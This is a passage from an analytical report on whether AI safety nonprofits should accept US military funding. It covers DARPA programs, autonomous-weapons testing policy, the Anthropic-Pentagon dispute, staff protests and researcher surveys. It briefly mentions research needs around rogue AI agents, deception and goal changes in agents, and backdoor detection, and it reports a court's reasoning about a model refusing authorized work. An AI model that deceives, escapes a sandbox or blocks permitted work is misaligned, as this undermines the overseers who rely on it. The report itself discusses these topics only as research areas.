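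However, the guide also covers problems with future systems. DARPA wants sandboxes designed on the assumption that the agent inside can't be trusted, and gives the example of an AI scientist that goes rogue. It also asks for tests for deception and for changes in an agent's goals, and for models that stop and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high. Many alignment researchers would study these problems without encouragement from the military.

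The department's leaders have been shifting research toward nearer-term uses. Michael told the senators that he had cut a list of 14 critical technology areas to six, including "applied artificial intelligence", and that DARPA was now under his leadership. At the same hearing, an Army official said that the Army's 2027 budget request reduced funding for basic research and increased it for applied research.

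The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to prioritize research on the reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability of AI. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers want. But the memorandum limits this research to what agencies need for their missions, so it offers little support for research on whether a mission should use AI at all.

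A small group that shifts its agenda to suit a defense funder has less time for other research. If two of its six researchers spend a year on controls for military agents, it loses a third of its capacity for other work that year, unless they would have done the same project anyway. Private donors have preferences too, so the defense-funded project should be compared with the one a donor would have funded.

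### Can a bad test result stop a weapon?

Assurance prevents accidents only if someone acts on the results. The main policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the approval process without adding major new limits.

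The directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

Before fielding a weapon, the department must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and will break off or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

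These requirements are demanding but not specific. The directive sets no passing score for AI, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that it has no specific AI testing protocols. The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A researcher who shows that a weapon misidentifies one target in a hundred has therefore not shown that it fails the policy, because officials decide whether that rate is acceptable.

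Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. If the reviewers don't approve, the directive's flowchart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment requires new reviews.

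The directive applies to different systems as follows:

| System | Must pass both senior reviews? | Must meet the directive's testing rules? |
|---|---|---|
| New weapon that selects and attacks people by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that defends a staffed base against incoming missiles | No | Yes |
| Unarmed drone | No | No |
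| Separate software that recommends targets | No | Probably not |
| Autonomous cyber tool | No | No |

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews but not the testing rules. Other policies may require tests for the systems in the last three rows. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should treat the software-driven process of finding and attacking targets as a weapon in its own right. That would give test results for such software a more formal role in decisions about its use.

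One of the reviewers, Michael, has competing duties. As under secretary for research and engineering, he helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development, and his office oversees testing during development. But he also told the senators that his mandate was to deliver battlefield-ready technology "at velocity and scale". The other reviewers can still refuse approval, but a nonprofit can't assume that everyone who reads a bad test result will be eager to act on it.

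### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

The department has been trying to field autonomous systems faster. In July 2025, Hegseth ordered the military to equip its forces with American-built drones. In January 2026, the department announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force.

In April 2026, officials approved new guidance on how the military chooses targets, but did not publish it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a chapter on the future envisions AI starting actions while people monitor it, and says that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts may be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and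 the chapter is about the future.

The presidential memorandum Donald Trump signed on June 5 ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. But it also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. Gallego asked in his letter what would protect troops and civilians if the update compressed testing or reduced human judgment.

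The 90 days ended in early September. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A nonprofit that is offered weapons work should check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text and, if so, especially whether it keeps the senior reviews and the testing rules.

Another memo shows how the department can make it harder to reject a system without abolishing any tests. On September 28, Hegseth told officials to speed up approval of systems that defend against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim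 approvals while the paperwork continues.

The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible for a radar that works the same way everywhere but riskier for AI, because a classifier tested in a desert may fail in snow, and someone has to recognize that the change in weather creates new risk. However, the memo covers only counter-drone systems and doesn't change the rules on when troops may use them.

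Two days later, Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee's draft of the next defense act would create a similar command with authority over operational testing. That command would test weapons it also wants to use, whereas IARPA had outsiders test the detectors in TrojAI. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had issued near-term deadlines for the new command.

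Not every rule has become looser. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that since September 8, people must review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical software. Enforcing such rules takes staff, but the GAO found that the division that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Four of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with those guidelines, which are not binding.

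A supplier also can't count on blocking a use it considers unsafe. The presidential memorandum tells agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use. A nonprofit that finds a dangerous flaw in a military system will usually have to persuade an official to act.

### Would the work happen anyway?

A nonprofit can judge a particular award by asking what would happen if it turned the money down. Someone else might do the work, and might not publish it.

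Suppose the nonprofit could join an AI Forge project on methods for finding out why an AI agent failed after a long series of actions. Companies that sell agents might develop such methods anyway, but they might keep them private, while an AI Forge team would release its software. A foundation might also pay for open research. If it would have funded the same project a year later, DARPA's money gives everyone, including foreign armies, the results a year sooner and frees the foundation's money for something else. In that case, the nonprofit's decision to join gives other safety researchers a useful tool but does little for the US military.

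The answer is different for AI Forge's original challenge on systems that keep learning in the field. DARPA wanted these systems because periodic retraining can be too slow in combat. Few safety donors would pay for this work, so the nonprofit might give the military something it would otherwise have lacked. A group that thinks such systems are too unpredictable for military use should decline the funding, even though it could publish everything.

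DARPA's SABER program, which tests the AI in military vehicles and aircraft, will go ahead without a nonprofit because defense companies are already under contract. A nonprofit could contribute only by finding flaws that those companies would miss. If it has a 20 percent chance of finding a serious flaw that they missed, and officials act on half of such findings, it has a 10 percent chance of preventing harm. Other safety researchers would probably learn nothing from the work, because DARPA may never publish the results.

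That could still be worthwhile if the flaw would have killed people. But some of the vehicles may be unarmed. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, so its senior reviewers may never see the test report. Before accepting, the nonprofit should find out which official will receive its findings and whether that person can delay deployment.

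## What does military money cost a nonprofit among AI safety researchers?

If a nonprofit accepts a defense project, even one it considers worth doing, researchers might refuse to work there, donors might object, colleagues abroad might keep their distance, and people might discount what the group says about military AI. No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers about defense funding, so the evidence comes mostly from other people, such as engineers at AI companies, machine learning academics, and employees who protested their employers' military contracts. It suggests that most AI researchers would tolerate open research funded by DARPA, but that many more would object to work on weapons.

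### Hiring and retention

In spring 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies to ask how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense. Of those who answered, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*).

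Willingness to do defense work depended heavily on the type of project. CSET described one of five hypothetical contracts to each person. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, eight people, or 42 percent, were willing. A majority also said they would be more willing to do defense work if the money was for basic research only.

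CSET asked 76 people which downsides of defense work they found personally compelling. They most often chose discomfort with how the Defense Department might use their work, and relatively few chose negative reactions from peers. The second result is mildly reassuring about reputation, though the survey didn't address reputation more directly. But 62 percent of the respondents worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, where it is easier to avoid a disapproving colleague than at a nonprofit with 15 employees.

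Only 160 people replied, or 4 percent of those CSET contacted. People who dislike the military may have been more likely to ignore the email. CSET removed references to national security from some invitations, and this made no clear difference to the response rate. Aiken and colleagues still warn against treating their results as definitive.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people whose work is probably closer to that of a safety nonprofit's staff. In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least some questions. One question was whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on particular military uses of AI. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons,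 compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the objectors what they would do if their organization took up such work. Thirty-one percent of all researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Saying this in a survey is easier than resigning, so the share who would really leave is probably smaller.

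These researchers also trusted the military much less than the public did. Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organizations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey.

Neither survey asked about the work a safety nonprofit would most likely do for DARPA, such as writing open-source software to test public models. There is little newer evidence. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the 2020 results with a later survey by RAND, a research nonprofit, and finds that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on defense projects. All these surveys predate the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which may have changed some people's minds.

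A small group should still expect some opposition. If 22 percent of AI professionals dislike defense projects, roughly the share in CSET's survey, a random team of 15 would include about three who do. The chance of having none is 0.78^15, or 2 percent. But safety nonprofits don't hire at random, and people who chose careers in reducing AI risks may feel more strongly about defense projects than most engineers do, in either direction. A director can ask the staff before writing a proposal.

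### Refusals and protests before 2026

SRI, one of the nonprofits in TrojAI, used to belong to Stanford University. In 1969, students occupied a campus laboratory in protest against secret and war-related research at Stanford and SRI. Many of them wanted the university to take tighter control of SRI and stop its military work. The trustees instead decided to separate SRI from the university. The separation took effect in 1970, and SRI kept its military customers.

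Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has refused military money for most of his career. In his essay *Why Don't I Take Military Funding?*, he recalls that when he finished his doctorate on how people learn their way around, the funder interested in his research wanted cruise missiles that could find their own targets. He had to switch for some years to medical reasoning, which civilian agencies would support, before he returned to robotics. His career shows that a researcher can succeed without military money. A safety nonprofit that refuses DARPA's money today has an easier choice, because philanthropists already pay for much of the same research.

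The best-known protest was at Google. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that identifies objects in images, and gave Google an 18-month contract. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. When Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about that decision a year later, 59 percent supported it and 9 percent opposed it.

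Google also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The protest therefore stopped one contract and changed the company's policy for about seven years.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose. Negotiations broke down in February 2026.

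According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. Anthropic filed suits in California and Washington, D.C., that involved different legal rules.

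In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond. An internal Pentagon memo had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" but did not require the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out Claude by September 30.

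Anthropic lost the Washington case on September 25, when a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could treat the company as a supply-chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the company's motives did not matter under the rule in that case. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build limits into Claude that stopped it from doing authorized work.

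The September ruling lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, but not in other work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. A safety nonprofit whose researchers write their code with Claude would probably need a different model for any project the department pays for. It might also be unable to use the department's funding to study Claude, which would be a serious loss for a group that compares leading models. A nonprofit should ask whether the restriction applies to its agreement, especially if it is a subaward.

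### How employees responded

Employees at other AI companies took Anthropic's side. In late February, more than 100 Google employees working on AI signed a letter asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to keep the company at a distance from the military, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026). Google and OpenAI employees also signed a joint letter urging both companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports over 600 signatures, but the site is obscure and the figure may be wrong.

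Google signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan compared the reaction with the Maven protest and judged that the employees now had less leverage (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In May, British employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, voted to unionize, partly in response to the deal (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

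The most directly relevant case for AI safety researchers is Alex Turner, who resigned from his safety job at Google DeepMind. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) explains his decision. He writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign, and that it then signed a contract with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner had organized a petition to Dean that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, and had written a 25-page alternative with contract language and an oversight system. Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, and he signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner updated the essay in August to say that Dean had since left Google.

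Turner also criticizes a nonprofit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. In a shorter version of the essay, published under his online name, TurnTrout, he alleges that it dropped a planned vote on the dispute and then said nothing for two months. This is only his account, but it suggests that a safety organization that takes no military money can still lose the respect of researchers who expected it to speak up about military AI.

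### What companies can show about nonprofits

These protests show that some AI researchers, including safety researchers, care enough about military work to give up a job over it, but the same people might not object to a DARPA award for open research. Google and Anthropic were negotiating over finished models that the military could use for surveillance or combat, whereas a nonprofit that develops a public method for detecting trojans supplies no such model and may know nothing about any particular weapon.

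The numbers are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind has thousands of employees, so 250 signatures could mean that most didn't object, or that many objectors were afraid to sign. A large company can easily replace one researcher, but a nonprofit with six researchers that loses one loses a sixth of its research staff, and perhaps the only person who understood part of the project.

On the other hand, a nonprofit's employees have more say. Its director can ask everyone's opinion in an afternoon and, if there is enough other funding, let objectors work on something else. Turner's complaint was partly about trust, since managers had told him one thing and done another. That can happen in a group of any size. A nonprofit that takes military money after promising never to will probably lose more goodwill than one that never made the promise.

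### Donors, foreign colleagues and credibility

There seems to be no documented case of a donor dropping an AI safety group because it took defense money. A major safety donor and the Pentagon have funded the same research at least once. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thank both Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Department of Defense program for social science. One jointly funded project doesn't show how donors would react to a larger defense contract in 2026. A nonprofit can ask its main donors how they would react, and should tell them if their grants will have to cover overhead that a defense award doesn't pay for.

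The effect on foreign colleagues is harder to judge, because CSET surveyed only people at US companies, and Zhang and colleagues received too few replies from researchers working in China to include them in their main comparison of trust. Some safety nonprofits bring Chinese and American scientists together to discuss the risks of AI, and a DARPA award could plausibly make that harder. A researcher at a Chinese university might have to explain to officials why they are meeting a US military contractor, even if the contract has nothing to do with the meeting. Many American researchers would be just as careful about a Chinese group funded by the People's Liberation Army. A nonprofit whose main work is this kind of dialogue has more to lose than one that rarely deals with China, and it might not learn that the award was keeping people away, because people who decline an invitation seldom give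 the real reason.

Military funding could raise or lower the nonprofit's credibility on military AI. Officers may listen more to a group that has tested a military system, while critics of the military may suspect the group of protecting its income. The survey by Zhang and colleagues is a counterexample to that suspicion, because it was partly paid for with defense money but found low trust in the military and broad support for Google's withdrawal from Maven. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledged the Pentagon's money, so readers can judge for themselves.

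The Anthropic case is less encouraging. If Judge Lin is right, the department punished a contractor for what it said in public. The company obtained a court order within a month of the designation, but it had the money for two lawsuits and received a great deal of press attention. A nonprofit with 15 employees might say less about autonomous weapons while its award is up for renewal. Nobody outside could prove that it had kept quiet, and for a group that advises the public on military AI, this may be the most serious drawback of military funding.

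### The argument on LessWrong

The AI safety community has begun to argue about defense funding on its forums, mainly because of AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In early 2026, it advertised a project called AICRAFT on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers read. DARPA was funding the project as a seedling, one of its small early-stage awards. Six researchers with risky, untested ideas would each get a team of AE Studio's engineers for two weeks. They had to spend only about two hours a week on the project and would receive $1,000. As far as AE Studio knew, DARPA had never worked directly with the alignment community before.

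Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist who describes himself as strongly anti-war, replied that an AI safety forum should not welcome such posts. He argued that militaries are among the worst possible actors for misusing AI and for building AI that is dangerous by design, so aligning a system with a military's wishes doesn't make it safe. He wanted AI to have firm moral principles, such as peace and respect for the law. He compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting for cleaner drilling at an environmental conference.

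Defenders of the project pointed out that it was basic research, in the same budget category as grants from the National Science Foundation. DARPA hopes for a military use even from basic research, though, which weakens this defense. They also argued that the department would build AI whether or not alignment researchers helped, and would build it less safely without them. That argument depends on whether the department would use what the researchers gave it.

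Other readers asked more practical questions about who would judge the proposals, who would own the results, and what they would have to do to publish. These responses suggest that openness matters even to people who might apply, but one objection in principle and a few questions are too few to measure community opinion.

Mike Vaiana, an alignment researcher at AE Studio, also announced AI Forge on LessWrong in June 2026 by reposting a letter from DARPA's program manager. He said he wanted to publicize the program, which he called a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. The post appears to have drawn no replies, which could mean that readers approved or that they weren't interested, since only universities could lead bids. AE Studio has since advertised another government-funded round of two-week projects, so the criticism evidently did not deter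 it. The company receives DARPA money, so it has a financial interest in this argument.

### The case for taking part

Safety researchers can support working with the military without trusting it. The Department of War already uses AI widely, and some of its systems can kill. If AI models can hide their intentions or behave unpredictably in new situations, a weapon or command system is one of the worst places for that to happen. Researchers who believe these risks are real have a strong reason to want their methods used in those systems, and the military may not adopt the methods without their help. A public tool for detecting backdoors does little good if nobody in the Army has heard of it, or if it fails on the Army's models and nobody who understands the tool is allowed to examine them.

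The military may also be an unusually good customer for alignment research. A company can release a chatbot that sometimes misbehaves and fix it the following week, but an officer who relies on AI in combat can't wait for a fix, so the military has more reason to pay for proof that a system will do what it should. Judd Stern Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, put this idea in the title of his essay, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). He also thought the timing was good because policymakers in Washington had recently begun to take advanced AI seriously. AE Studio hopes that small successes will persuade the government to spend much more on alignment than philanthropists can.

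Working with the agencies also lets researchers learn how officials choose, test and approve systems, and it lets officials learn whom to call when a model behaves strangely. Just under half of respondents to CSET's question about benefits chose the ability to influence the department. Respondents who had worked on defense projects were more positive about such work than those who hadn't, though people who already liked the military were probably more likely to take those jobs.

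Safety researchers could help restrain the government as well as equip it. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a LessWrong post that discusses OpenAI's deal with the department, argues that AI can scale up both surveillance and oversight, but that people urgently need to build the tools for oversight. A nonprofit that knows how military systems work would be better able to build them.

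The weak point in this case is the assumption that the department will listen. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Anthropic, with a far larger contract than any safety nonprofit is likely to get, could not make the Pentagon accept two restrictions. A nonprofit with a $300,000 award would have almost no power to set conditions on how the military uses AI. It would have a better chance of influencing officials by giving them something they want, such as a test that finds a fault before an enemy does.

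### Rules for accepting the money

A nonprofit can limit some of these problems by deciding what funding it will accept before anyone makes an offer, and publishing the decision. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, takes no money from any government, so nobody can plausibly accuse it of protecting a defense contract. A safety group that mainly comments on military policy might do the same. One that mainly builds tools might instead accept only unclassified work that it is free to publish, refuse work on weapons, and list the amount of every award on its website.

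Stanford has had an open-research rule of this kind since the protests of 1969. It generally bars secret research but lets professors take defense money. For a safety nonprofit, such a rule would prevent most of the problems with foreign staff and unpublished results. It wouldn't satisfy people who share Rorvig's view, because they object to the funder, not secrecy.

A cap on any one funder's share of the budget protects the nonprofit's independence. GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, has had a policy of limiting any single funder to 20 percent of its operating budget. For a safety nonprofit that spends $3 million a year, the same cap would be $600,000. A $300,000 share of an AI Forge project would fit under it, but a CLARA award at the full $1 million a year would not. Under such a cap, the nonprofit could lose its defense money without a crisis like the Alan Turing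 Institute's. But many safety groups would have to exempt their largest private donor, and should then explain why they are stricter with DARPA.

These rules are useful only if they are hard to drop when a large offer arrives. Google removed its pledge on weapons even though the pledge was public. A nonprofit could require a board vote and several months' public notice before any change, which would give its staff and donors time to object or leave before the first payment.
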